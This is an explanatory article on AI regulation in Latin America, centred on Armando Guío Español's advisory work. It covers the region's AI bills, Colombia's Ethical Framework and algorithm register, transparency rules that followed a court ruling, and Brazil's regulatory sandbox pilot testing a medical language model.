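# Armando Guío Español on AI governance for Latin America and the Global South

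## Guío's career and the growth of AI bills in Latin America

Armando Guío Español is a Colombian lawyer who advises governments on how to regulate artificial intelligence. He works mainly on Latin America and has specialised in regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited, supervised settings where firms test a technology, sometimes with some rules relaxed. His advice combines published rules without penalties, supervised testing, laws that fit local conditions, and cooperation between countries. When he began advising, the region's governments were writing AI strategies. Their legislatures have since turned to legislation, with several hundred bills, which puts his preference for lighter instruments under much more pressure than before.

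### Posts and advisory work

Guío graduated in law from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá in 2014, then took a master's in law at Harvard (2016) and another in public policy at Oxford (2018). He was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, in 2018–2019 and remains affiliated with it. According to an older Berkman Klein profile, he also worked as a consultant for CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, and in that role led the design of the region's first governmental council on AI. According to *Armando Guio-Espanol*, his profile on the OECD's AI policy site, he designed Colombia's first AI strategy, led work on the country's non-binding guide to ethical AI (the Ethical Framework), and advised Brazilian authorities on a sandbox for generative AI.

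He is now executive director of the Global Network of Internet & Society Centers, a coalition of more than 100 academic institutions, according to a newer Berkman Klein Center profile. He sits on expert groups of the International Telecommunication Union and UNICEF. Rice University's Baker Institute lists him as a nonresident scholar at its centre for the United States and Mexico and as a member of an OECD expert group on AI and risk. Finding his work may require searching several spellings, since the Baker Institute shortens his surname to "Guio" and the OECD site uses "Guio-Espanol".

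In most of these jobs he has worked with the officials who write and carry out rules, which may help explain his interest in instruments that a ministry can start without waiting for a legislature. He has also often advised the governments whose policies he discusses. His assessments of Colombia's strategy and Brazil's sandbox concern projects he worked on, and the newer Berkman Klein profile lists unnamed "industry leaders" among the people he advises. The profiles come from institutions that host him or work with him, so they are good evidence of which posts he has held but weaker evidence for words like "first" and "pioneer".

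### Soft law, binding regulation and the EU model

Governments can adopt soft law or binding regulation. Soft law means published rules or guidance, such as a government's ethics guide, that carry no legal penalty for non-compliance. Binding regulation is law that a public authority can enforce, usually with sanctions. Whether the authority can do so in practice depends on state capacity, which is the staff, skills, money and institutions that a government needs to carry out and enforce its rules. In *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, Arias Rivera (2026) writes that enforcing an AI law takes officials who understand the systems, a way to inspect them, and usable sanctions. It also takes working relations with foreign regulators, because the companies that build the most powerful models are mostly abroad.

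Most general AI bills in the cases below are risk-based, meaning that the duties they impose grow with the risk of an AI system's use. They are modelled on the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, which sorts uses into tiers and bans the most dangerous, such as subliminal manipulation and the social scoring of citizens. For high-risk uses in fields such as health, education and employment, the provider, roughly the firm that develops a system, must document it, manage its risks and demonstrate compliance. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must ensure human oversight and monitoring. Other uses require only disclosure: users must be told that a chatbot is not human, and AI-generated content must be labelled. The remaining uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no new duties. Because the tier depends on the use, the same language model can be lightly regulated when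 it drafts advertisements and heavily regulated when it ranks job applicants. Latin American legislators have been borrowing this design before its most demanding part has taken effect, since the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until 2027 and 2028, as Lozano (2026) points out in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia Artificial?*.

### From strategies to bills

Between about 2019 and 2022, Latin American governments working on AI typically produced strategies. Chile commissioned a national AI policy in 2020 and published it in 2021. The policy did not propose a general AI law and relied instead on better rules for data protection, cybersecurity and digital government. Colombia also started with ethics guidance, strategies and roadmaps, and left legislation for last. Such documents commit a government to plans and spending but place no enforceable duties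 on companies.

Legislators then acted quickly. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) maintain a database of AI rules, which they draw on in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, an August report from the Universidad de los Andes. As of 3 July 2026, the database held 716 instruments, counting both binding rules and drafts, from 23 countries and territories. Governments and legislatures started no more than 38 in any year from 2007 to 2022, but they started 156 in 2023, 216 in 2024 and 206 in 2025. Brazil (212), Mexico (126), Colombia (101), Argentina (95) and Peru (73) account for about 85% of the total.

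Of the 716 instruments, only 109 are general AI laws or bills of the European kind. Another 268 deal centrally with AI but address only one problem, for example through a change to the criminal code. The remaining 339 are broader laws with substantial passages on AI, rules that authorise its use in a sector such as health or justice, and texts that mention it in passing. In July, 423 instruments were still pending, 165 had been archived, and 113 had been approved. The region therefore has more than a hundred binding AI rules, which Gutiérrez and Hurtado think the public debate tends to miss, but few of them resemble the EU AI Act.

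At the July 2026 webinar on which the report is based, Gutiérrez spoke of a regulatory "tsunami". The report adds that it has not subsided, but its own figures make that doubtful. The database has 26 new instruments for the first half of 2026, about a quarter of the previous year's pace. Election calendars in Peru, Colombia and Brazil may explain the drop, or the researchers may not have entered everything yet. Gutiérrez also questioned whether legislatures have the "bandwidth" to debate so many bills seriously, and that concern seems better founded.

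### Peru: a statute with few duties for companies

Peru's Law 31814, of July 2023, was the first law in Latin America specifically about promoting the use of AI. Gutiérrez and Hurtado cite an analysis by Gianfranco Mejía of the Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas, who describes the law as a short declaration of principles without concrete obligations.

The obligations came with the implementing rules, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, which the government published on 9 September 2025. A first draft, in May 2024, covered only the public sector. A second, in November 2024, added the private sector, and Mejía thought its demands on private firms went beyond what a promotional law could support. The final version covers both sectors but places more obligations on the state. It prohibits uses of AI that pose undue risk, permits high-risk uses with restrictions, and applies general principles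 to uses with acceptable risk. Public bodies must carry out an impact analysis for high-risk systems, while private organizations may choose whether to do so.

Supervision is split the same way. The lead authority, the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, checks what public bodies do and reports to the national comptroller, but it cannot inspect or fine companies. Oversight of the private sector is spread across other bodies, including the sector regulators, the competition and consumer agency, the data protection authority and the cybercrime police. By the definitions above, much of Peru's AI law works as soft law for businesses, even though Congress passed it as a statute.

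The decree took effect on 22 January 2026, and its specific duties phase in between September 2026 and September 2030. Mejía expects a legal fight once they reach private firms, which could argue that a decree cannot create duties that have no basis in the parent law. The decree is more vulnerable to that argument because its drafters included material that would normally be in a strategy or in the statute itself. They did so because Peru approved its national AI strategy only in April 2026, nearly three years after the law, and still has no ethics guidelines. By August 2026, the government had not developed the regulatory sandbox that the decree provides for.

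### Brazil: through the Senate, held in the Chamber

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would go further than Peru's statute. The version that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 classifies AI systems by level of risk, based on each system's effect on human life and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, and the text reached the floor only after a deal between the party blocs. The bill would also make AI developers pay the holders of rights in creative and journalistic work. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) discusses this provision.

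The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because deputies were still drafting their version and he wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Senate support matters because any text the Chamber amends has to go back there. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, which left companies in what Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) called a regulatory vacuum. The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada no Brasil* (2026), and on 5 November, according to Caldero's article of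 that date.

"Vacuum" is a little strong. In 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court issued a resolution on generative AI in elections, and Startupi itself describes the court's requirements for the 2026 campaign as immediate and severe. The court could act while Congress was still negotiating a framework for the whole economy because it had a defined field and existing powers over candidates.

### Colombia: a bill that lapsed before the new Congress

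Colombia's general AI bill lapsed on 19 June 2026, a month before the new members of Congress took their seats.

The ministers of science, education and information technology, together with some thirty members of Congress, had filed it on 28 July 2025 as Bill 043 in the Senate, later 324 in the Chamber. It merged more than thirteen earlier initiatives. In Minciencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025), a short public guide, the science ministry presented the bill as adaptive and friendly to innovation. The rapporteurs' report, in the official Gaceta del Congreso (2025), is more specific. It lists four levels:

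- critical risk, which the bill would generally prohibit;
- high risk, with impact assessments, audits and controls;
- systems whose operators must tell users that they are using AI;
- minimal or no risk, left to self-regulation and good practice.

The rapporteurs wrote that this approach adopted the standards of the European regulation. High-risk uses would have included hiring, state subsidies, predictions of reoffending and criminal investigations. The science ministry would have led a new national AI authority with power to issue binding technical opinions on risk. Serious breaches could have led to fines or the suspension or closure of a system. The bill also allowed for supervised testing in a regulatory sandbox.

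The bill had strong formal backing. President Gustavo Petro asked Congress in September 2025 to treat it as urgent, a joint group from both chambers met at least three times, and the rapporteurs recommended approval in December. A coalition of interested parties sent the committees its comments in Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor's *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026), dated 26 March. No vote followed. The technology industry's association had asked Congress to shelve the bill, arguing, as Lozano reports, that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. Those figures support an argument about costs for small firms, but they are less relevant to state agencies that score citizens for subsidies, which the bill also covered.

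The legal reason the bill lapsed is less clear than the date. In Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*, published in September 2026, Lozano cites the rule that a bill expires if it does not finish the legislative process within two annual sessions, but this bill had used only one. It more likely lapsed under a separate rule that a bill must pass its first debate before the session ends to carry over to the next. It was the second general AI bill to lapse in about a year, after Bill 442 of 2025, which had also followed the European model.

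New proposals appeared almost at once. Lozano counted at least three general bills in September and mentioned two in October, one in each chamber. The best documented is Bill 025 of 2026, which members of the Historic Pact, Petro's party, introduced in the Chamber. It again applies risk tiers, makes the science ministry the national AI authority, and provides for sanctions. Arias Rivera accepts its purpose but doubts that Colombia has the state capacity to run it. He asks who would carry out the oversight and with what budget, and how a small local company could assess a foreign model without access to its training data or internal documentation. Petro's party has meanwhile left office. The new government of Abelardo de la Espriella has AI regulation on its agenda, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), but the new bills were still in progress in early October.

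Colombia did pass one narrow AI measure. Law 2502 of 2025, which the Constitutional Court upheld in July 2026, increases the penalty for impersonating someone when the offender uses AI. Gutiérrez and Hurtado see the same pattern in Peru and Chile, where targeted reforms and agency rules have taken effect more easily than comprehensive laws. Chile's general AI bill has lost momentum under President José Antonio Kast, whose government has announced a replacement text. But targeted laws leave much uncovered. Outside the criminal code, Colombia's AI-specific policy in late 2026 still rests largely on a 2025 national policy document and on the Ethical Framework that Guío drafted, which no authority can enforce.

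## Non-binding ethics rules and public registers of algorithms

The Ethical Framework began in August 2020 as a discussion draft that Guío wrote for the office of President Iván Duque while working as a consultant for CAF. In the draft, *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Guío Español (2020) explained why he would start with ethics. He expected an ethical debate to produce some consensus on the limits of AI and to disrupt innovation less than regulation would. Meanwhile, the state could explore the technology and gather evidence that might justify binding rules later. He saw ethics as a first stage and thought its principles would probably become the foundation of future regulation.

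That plan works only if the government finds out which agencies use AI and with what results. Otherwise, it will know little more when it legislates than it did when it published its principles. The Framework's tool for gathering this evidence was an algorithm register, a public list in which state bodies describe the AI systems they use and each system's risks and safeguards.

### Drafting the Ethical Framework

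Duque opened a public consultation on the draft in late 2020. More than 25 people joined a roundtable on the passages about young people, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Policy Practice on AI Hosts Expert Review*. The government also held discussion tables with international organisations, NGOs, companies, students and university leaders. At one technical table, companies told regulators where the proposed tools might hinder innovation. At another, universities asked for ethics teaching in AI courses. *The Colombian case*, a 2021 paper on the Framework by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, says the conclusions of each table went into the final version. It gives no example of a passage that changed, so it is hard to tell whose comments influenced the text.

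Guío had drafted the Framework for both the public and private sectors, but the version that the Presidency published in October 2021 is a soft-law guide for public bodies, according to David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez (2023), in *Transparencia algorítmica y Estado Abierto en Colombia*. Muñoz and his co-authors wanted companies to test the Framework through policy prototyping before anyone drafted a private-sector edition.

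The Framework has nine principles: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control of an AI system's decisions, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the prevalence of children's rights, and social benefit. Each applies to the data, the algorithm, and the practices of the people who build and use the system. Guío warned in his draft that a framework for everyone could not specify who should carry out the principles in each sector or how, and that individual organisations would have to decide this.

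To help them, the Framework provides eight tools. Besides the register, they include an algorithm assessment, which maps how far a system meets the principles, and data cleansing, which aims to reduce errors and prejudice in the data. The others are privacy impact assessments, ethical risk management, internal codes of conduct, "intelligent explanation" and a legitimacy assessment. The government also planned to put an ethicist on an AI task force in the president's office. The ethicist could decide how much human intervention a decision needed and monitor models already in use.

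### Why principles fail to reach practice

By 2021 there was no shortage of AI principles. Muñoz and colleagues cite a count of more than 84 public-private initiatives that had produced some, and they give five reasons why so few had affected practice:

- No global consensus exists on what an ethical AI system is.
- Many systems are "black boxes": people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the system gets from one to the other.
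- Policymakers are generally aware of ethics, while developers give priority to innovation and economic growth.
- The people who design and deploy AI have too little education in ethics.
- Principles come without practical tools or any way to hold someone to account.

Black boxes, distance from developers and poor training are largely problems of state capacity. Most AI research and development takes place outside Latin America, so foreign firms often hold the knowledge needed to inspect a system. A government that buys such a system may be unable to explain it to its citizens. The paper's example is Uruguay, where the state relied on a private black-box system to allocate police resources. Four years later, CONPES (2025), the Colombian government's economic and social policy council, acknowledged in its national AI policy that the country still had low capacity to develop AI and use it ethically.

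Weak capacity, which Arias Rivera treated as a reason to doubt Colombia's 2026 bill, is also a problem for soft law. An agency that does not understand a system it has bought cannot describe the risks accurately in a register, and the officials who read the entry may be unable to spot the mistake. Non-binding rules take fewer resources to issue, but an agency still needs the same resources to find out how a system works.

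### The case for soft law and collaborative governance

Muñoz and his co-authors see three advantages in soft law. Governments can adopt it through simpler procedures than binding rules require, and they can update it as the technology changes. Companies and agencies are less afraid to use AI when they do not face sanctions. The authors add that if the public sector goes first, its example makes ethics guides for companies more credible.

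Whether less fear of sanctions is an advantage depends on what people then do with AI. Some fear would have been useful in two cases the paper describes. A platform in the Argentine province of Salta used women's personal data without consent to identify early pregnancies, and a woman in Rio de Janeiro went to prison because a camera system had misidentified her as a fugitive.

The paper combines soft law with collaborative governance, in which government and private parties, including NGOs and civil society, jointly set a policy's goals and means. The authors expect five benefits. Officials learn what companies know about the technology and where the market is failing. Joint rules have more legitimacy in areas where the government acting alone might seem out of place. The rules can keep pace with the technology. Companies avoid spending research money on systems that later rules would restrict,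 and they gain a competitive advantage from products that the public accepts more readily.

The first of these benefits is also the riskiest. If companies know more than their regulator, they can choose what to share, and they have an interest in the resulting rules. Muñoz and his co-authors raise the concern that some citizens have more resources than others to take part in joint policymaking. That concern applies at least as strongly to a company explaining which tools would hinder innovation.

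The authors acknowledge other weaknesses, including the risk of "ethics washing", in which governments and companies keep producing principles while unethical uses continue. They cite a study, which they attribute to the Association for Computing Machinery, that found no evidence that a code of ethics influences software developers' decisions. They also concede that most ethical principles in Latin America, including some in the Framework, lack a method for putting them into effect. In their closing recommendations, they even call for firmer government action to regulate AI.

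This candour matters because all three were insiders. Guío had drafted the Framework, and the university's catalogue entry for their publication places Muñoz and Tamayo in the Colombian Presidency. Muñoz had reviewed the 2020 draft, and Karisma, a Colombian civil society organisation, credits Tamayo with co-writing the final version. Karisma has asked the state to be clearer about the legal effects of its AI rules and the evidence behind them. Others reject the voluntary approach. A 2023 Colombian law article is titled *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* ("The need for a mandatory ethical and legal framework").

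### The design of the algorithm register

Colombia took the idea of a register from Amsterdam and Helsinki and applied it to a whole country. As Muñoz and his co-authors describe it, the process has four steps:

1. A public body describes its project and how it uses AI.
2. It identifies the ethical risks, what it is doing to reduce them, and how it prevents discrimination.
3. It gives contact details for the people who manage the project.
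4. The entry goes online, where the government can monitor progress and citizens can send questions, concerns or examples of good practice.

An agency that ignores the principles faces no penalty. The authors instead expect a "competition" in which agencies follow the principles to gain a good public reputation. They also expect officials to justify their choices when citizens write in.

Publicity can replace sanctions in this way only if agencies register, people read the entries, and a poor entry has consequences for the agency. An agency with something to hide can avoid this scrutiny by not registering. The paper is unclear about whether registration is mandatory. It says in one passage that all public entities using AI "must report", but in another that the Framework only encourages them to.

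A register entry could clarify what the AI tool in the paper's adoption example did. The Colombian Family Welfare Institute (ICBF), which handles adoptions, used an AI system in the interviews its psychosocial teams conduct to judge whether a person or family is suitable to adopt. Muñoz and his co-authors present this as AI for social benefit in a single sentence, without specifying whether the system transcribed answers, flagged inconsistencies or scored the applicants.

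An entry in the register would have to settle that. The ICBF would need to explain how much weight its staff gave the output, which bears on the principle of human control. It would also need to consider, for instance, whether a model trained on past approvals might repeat old prejudices against single or poor applicants, and how the agency protected intimate family information. A rejected applicant would have someone to contact, but the entry would describe the system in general, not how it had affected that applicant's case, and the child, whose rights the Framework puts first, would be unlikely to read it.

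Public pressure helped to end another ICBF system, though not through a register. From 2020 the institute used a tool called BETTO to rank organisations that wanted to run early-childhood services. Associations of community mothers, who had provided such services for years, protested in 2021 that the process was opaque and shut them out. In La Guajira, BETTO ranked one association first, yet the ICBF gave the contract to the organisation in fourth place. The institute dropped BETTO in November 2023, after an internal audit found that people could frequently modify the system and that its selections did not match the quality criteria. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez think the protests contributed to that audit. Rejected adoption applicants are unlikely to have the organisations, sympathetic union or press coverage that the mothers had.

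### Six entries and a lapsed licence

The government launched the register in 2022 as an online dashboard, with a 37-page manual for the officials who had to fill in the form. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez found the entries relevant and complete, but the dashboard listed only six systems. Each entry covered the system's cost, funding, purpose, main difficulties and conformity with the Framework.

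Many more were in use. In 2021, 233 public bodies had told the government that they used AI or robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office tasks). A Universidad del Rosario database published in June 2023 listed 113 automated decision systems in the public sector. Six is about 5% of 113. The comparison is rough, since some automated systems do not use AI and the 233 are organisations rather than systems, but those differences are too small to explain the gap. The technology ministry ran two other lists, which had 16 and six systems, and some systems appeared on more than one list. Gutiérrez helped build the Rosario database, so the benchmark is partly his own, but the database is public and draws on about 300 public sources.

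The register stayed online for about nine months after the Duque government ended. In early 2023, Gustavo Petro's administration abolished the presidential office that supported it, and the data went offline in May. A former official, speaking anonymously, told the researchers that the government had not renewed its licence for Power BI, the Microsoft software that displayed the entries. However, a later official guide, MinTIC's *Uso responsable de la IA*, again offers public bodies ethical guidance based on OECD and United Nations principles.

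Soft law does not explain all of this. A presidential directive of March 2021 had already given national executive agencies duties of algorithmic transparency. In July 2022, weeks before Duque left office, the government issued Decree 1263, which extended those duties to other public bodies and provided for the dashboard. Agencies still registered few systems, and the next government let the dashboard lapse. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez conclude that binding rules do not guarantee transparency either.

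The 2021 paper's prediction that agencies would compete for a good reputation has less support. The register had only six entries, so agencies had little to compete over and lost nothing visible by staying out. Muñoz and his co-authors had also used human control as their example of an actionable principle, because the register provided a practical tool for it. That tool became unavailable when the dashboard went offline.

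Chile offers some evidence that a fuller list can change what agencies do. Gutiérrez and Hurtado cite Danielle Zaror of the Universidad de Chile, who described an exercise to map the state's algorithms. It found that algorithms were allocating social benefits without people's knowledge and that people had no way to contest the results. Appeal and explanation procedures followed. The exercise also found that agencies were reporting simple automation as AI, so even a well-run list needs someone to check the entries.

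### Binding transparency duties after the CoronApp ruling

A lawsuit led to stronger duties. In August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui asked Colombia's National Digital Agency for the source code of CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app, which some workers had to use for several months. The agency refused, citing copyright and users' privacy, and two lower courts accepted the refusal.

The Constitutional Court overturned those decisions on 26 February 2025 in *Sentencia T-067/25*. The judges found that the authorities had violated Upegui's right to public information because they had not shown that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm greater than the benefit. The authorities could have published the code and protected the personal data separately. The Court also treated algorithmic transparency as part of the constitutional right of access to public information. It ordered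 the digital agency, the inspector general and the ombudsman to issue minimum standards within six months.

Those standards are the Procuraduría General de la Nación and Defensoría del Pueblo's *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025), dated 30 September. They apply to every branch and level of the state and to private organisations that perform public functions. Each body must publish on its website nine items about every system, including its purpose, its developer, the types of data it uses, and a contact for objections. It must update these items every year. If it withdraws a system, it has three months to publish the reasons.

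Stricter duties apply to sensitive uses, such as allocating benefits, predicting crime or supporting services for children. The public body must analyse the system's impact before deployment and publish the main findings. It must also disclose the decision criteria, the origin of any training data, the measures against risk, and how a person can have a decision reviewed. The ICBF's adoption tool would fall into this group if the institute still uses it. Applicants could then learn which factors the system uses and how to challenge the outcome. This is considerably more than public bodies were asked to disclose in the voluntary register.

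The directive does less about the state's dependence on suppliers. Contracts must include clauses urging vendors to provide the required information, but these may not help much if a foreign company refuses. An agency asked for source code can give a plain-language explanation instead. The draft was more restrictive, with copyright as its first principle of interpretation. Karisma (2025) objected that this would give copyright too much weight over the whole directive, and the final text has no such principle.

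Some institutions have started to comply. Banco de la República, the central bank, publishes an inventory of its algorithmic systems on a page it last updated in March 2026. The state's Territorial Renewal Agency has declared that it uses none, according to Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos' *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration*. The old dashboard could not distinguish an agency without AI from one that had not filled in the form. Two examples are too few to judge compliance across the state. The annual survey that every public body must now complete is a better measure, with the first results due in March 2026.

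The directive partly supports Guío's view that ethics prepares the ground for regulation, since its preamble cites the Ethical Framework. But its legal force comes from a 2014 transparency law and the Court's ruling. The evidence that persuaded the judges came from a dispute that one citizen had begun over an app before the register existed.

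## Testing rules in regulatory sandboxes before enacting them

A regulatory sandbox lets a government collect evidence about an AI system while the developer can still change the system and legislators can still change the rule, without waiting for a lawsuit like the one over CoronApp. Sandboxes suit Guío's 2020 plan to learn about the technology before considering binding rules. He later helped propose one in Brazil, where the preparations alone have taken considerable time and staff.

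### How a sandbox works

A regulator should start with a legal question it cannot settle by reading the law. For example, a data protection statute may entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, but the regulator may not know how good an explanation a language model can give. The regulator then invites firms to apply, often in groups that work on one technology or in one sector. Before the test starts, the firm and the regulator agree on what they will test, which data they will use, and what would make them stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, tests can last from three months to two years, with regular contact throughout.

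During the test, the regulator may suspend a rule for the participants or leave every rule in force and offer guidance. Any suspension ends with the test, and the firm must then comply in full, change the product or withdraw it. The regulator often then writes a report with lessons, technical guidance or compliance tools, which it may publish or share only with the legislature and other agencies. Publication matters because otherwise the participants get advice that their competitors never see.

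Policy prototyping, which Guío and his co-authors had proposed for the Ethical Framework, begins with a draft rule instead of a product. Organisations follow the draft as if it were in force, and the people running the trial record what compliance costs, which passages confuse people and whether anything improves. Suppose a health ministry wants medical chatbots to explain their advice. In a sandbox, it could watch one chatbot in use and see what explanations it produces under existing law. In a prototype, it could give several hospitals a draft rule requiring explanations and compare how they carry it out. The ministry would learn more about the technology from the sandbox and more about its own drafting from the prototype.

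Both methods could help officials who know less about AI than the firms they regulate. *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (Guedes, Moraes et al., 2023), a consultation paper Guío wrote with eight others, argues that sandboxes narrow this gap by giving policymakers access to more advanced systems and evidence for new rules. Officials in a sandbox can watch a firm's system run and check whether it matches the description the firm would give in an ordinary consultation.

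Running a sandbox still requires people who can interpret the results. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies capacity, coordination and attracting firms as challenges even for EU member states. Governments with few AI specialists may therefore have the most trouble running a sandbox, although they may also learn the most from it.

Governments usually promote sandboxes as a way to encourage innovation, but the evidence that they do so is mixed. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in Britain's financial technology sandbox raised 15% more capital, but Hellmann and colleagues revisited the analysis and found no statistically significant effect overall. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025), which compares cases in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, treats learning as the better goal, especially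 where no AI law exists yet. The article cites Guío for the idea that a sandbox can test regulation as well as technology. Learning is a more realistic goal than innovation, but it is also easier to claim, because officials who spend months with a firm will nearly always learn something. Checking whether a rule changes as a result would be a stricter test of a sandbox.

### Colombia: privacy by design

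Under President Duque, Colombia's government drew up a conceptual model for AI sandboxes. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which enforces data protection law, ran a sandbox on privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a system from the start. The agency did not need a new statute because it could use its existing power to interpret the law. Officials expected to learn how the developers worked, and developers could find out how the law applied to their projects before launching them.

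In 2024, the superintendence issued External Circular 002, the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI. The circular calls for stronger anonymisation and detailed records of how developers design their systems. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* says that the sandbox facilitated the circular. If so, Colombia has already followed the sequence Guío favours, a test and then a rule, though the superintendence might have issued similar guidance anyway once chatbots became common. It also already had powers and a statute to interpret in this field. A congress drafting a general AI law would have to answer many questions that a privacy sandbox doesn't address, such as who pays when a system gives harmful advice.

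### Brazil: from consultation to pilot

ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, opened its consultation on 2 October 2023. Five people at the authority and four from CAF, including Guío, wrote the paper, drawing on CAF's methods for sandboxes in the region. They proposed to test machine learning, including generative AI, in a structured experiment that the regulator, firms and other interested parties would carry out together. Brazil's law on start-ups already allowed regulators to waive some rules during such experiments. According to the paper, a waiver is not always necessary, and the purpose was not to eliminate regulation.

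The project also had a less neutral purpose. Guedes and colleagues wrote that it would reinforce ANPD's role as the potential central authority for AI regulation in Brazil. An agency that hopes to gain powers from a successful pilot is not the best judge of whether it succeeded, so outsiders need to see the results.

ANPD called for participants in 2025 and chose three firms that October. Metatext has a security platform for generative AI and autonomous agents. Synapse AI is developing a system to manage passenger flow in rail transport. Prevvine offers STAIDOC, a medical platform that uses language models customised for Brazil. Three firms cannot represent the market, and a firm that expects to do badly under inspection has little reason to volunteer. None of the three is one of the large foreign developers whose models Latin American governments most need to understand.

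A team at the University of São Paulo designed the tests, which ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* describes. There are six cycles. The opening one is for preparation, and each of the others has three phases:

- Before the test, the firm documents its system, its data, its transparency measures and any other regulators with authority over it.
- During the test, specialists try the system on simulated or controlled real cases and may attack it to find weaknesses. They rank the risks by probability and impact, and check which safeguards the firm has put in place and which it has only promised.
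- After the test, each firm receives a written opinion that guides the next cycle.

The researchers also assess every firm against UNESCO's ethical framework for AI. Where possible, they record a starting value for each indicator so that ANPD can tell whether risks fell or documentation improved. At the end of the sixth cycle, ANPD wants a consolidated set of regulatory suggestions based on the test data. This requirement gives the pilot a better chance of affecting policy than a general promise to share lessons.

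### Prevvine's medical language model

The pilot's first cycle began on 18 March 2026, when Prevvine received two forms. The firm had to use one to describe the model's architecture, the flow of data and the circumstances in which nobody should use the system. The same form asked whether any outside service the firm relied on updated automatically, because testing a model reveals little about the one a supplier later replaces it with. The firm used the other form to rate the maturity of each critical component on a nine-step scale.

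The researchers chose HarpIA, an open-source tool from their own university for evaluating language models. It stores each prompt and answer with the evaluator's judgement, so they can find the point in a long conversation where the answers get worse. Connecting it to Prevvine's system took three rounds of adjustments. According to ANPD's first monitoring report, *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, the firm had met its goal for the cycle once the connection worked and an evaluation questionnaire was set up.

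In the planned tests, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil would each enter 30 prompts. The total of 150 prompts would be enough to expose common faults, but a dangerous error that occurs once in a thousand answers would have only about a 14% chance of appearing.

Even the preparation gave ANPD some idea of where problems might lie. It noted that Prevvine needed to do more to explain its answers, suit its language to different readers and make its information traceable. The firm also needed ways to record and correct answers, and clear rules on who could access what. Health regulations might apply alongside data protection law, which could require further analysis. ANPD presented all of these as points to follow up, not as conclusions about compliance.

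Many of the other lessons were about how to run a sandbox. The researchers found that they needed clear and complete technical descriptions from the firms, and a protocol on synthetic data, the artificial records that stand in for those of real people. Firms had been emailing documents to the university coordinator instead of putting them on the shared platform. Metatext had to narrow its test before it could take part.

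### What the pilot costs

It took many people to produce these modest results. Apart from ANPD's directors, the credits in the test method list 34 people: 11 at the authority, 13 in the university team, two international consultants, three HarpIA specialists and five medical collaborators. They may not all work on the pilot full time, but that is still more than 11 people for each firm. The university supplies much of the expertise, which is a sensible way for a regulator to make up for limited state capacity, but some of the knowledge may leave with the researchers when the project ends.

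Close contact with firms also brings a risk of influence. According to the meeting schedule, Prevvine's own team was to draft the questionnaire for evaluating its system. The firm's help is useful because it knows what the product is for, but whoever writes the questions can steer evaluators away from weak spots. The doctors limit that danger by entering their own prompts. The method also allows outside parties to comment.

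The consultation paper Guío co-authored partly addresses this worry by including "other stakeholders" in its definition of a sandbox. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* argues that regulators already depend on what developers know, so avoiding sandboxes would not solve the problem. That is true, but in a sandbox the regulator also works with the firm week after week to make its product succeed. Publishing the questionnaire and the doctors' scores would be a better answer, because outsiders could then judge the test themselves.

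The objection that sandboxes delay regulation is harder to answer. Nearly two and a half years passed between the consultation and the first cycle, and people were using medical chatbots throughout. The consultation paper's reply is that a sandbox does not remove existing law, and Brazil's data protection law does continue to apply. But a system can handle a patient's data lawfully and still recommend the wrong dose. The case for testing first is strongest where officials do not yet know what rule would work, and much weaker for harms they already understand.

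### Testing inside a binding law

The EU placed its sandboxes inside the AI Act, so participating firms test how to meet duties that legislators have already adopted. The Act sets out no exemptions from other laws for participants, who remain liable for harm. Spain closed its sandbox in June 2026 after 11 systems had completed it, according to the Spanish government's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Officials have published the technical guides to the high-risk requirements that they developed and improved during the sandbox, so firms that did not take part can use them too.

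Whether a sandbox comes before or after the law affects what happens if the sandbox fails. The AI Act's duties would still take effect even if officials had learned nothing from Spain's sandbox, whereas if ANPD's pilot yields no lessons, Brazilians will have only their existing laws until Congress acts. But Spanish officials who found a duty pointless could do little more than write guidance and ask the EU to amend the Act, while Brazil can still write a different rule.

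In practice, the two approaches are more similar than they seem. Spain finished its tests before the EU's high-risk rules apply, so firms have time to use the guides. Brazil's Senate passed its risk-based bill 15 months before the first cycle of ANPD's pilot, though the pilot's evidence could still reach the Chamber of Deputies or the officials who write detailed rules under an eventual law. Peru's decree and Colombia's lapsed bill also provided for sandboxes within binding rules, much as the EU does.

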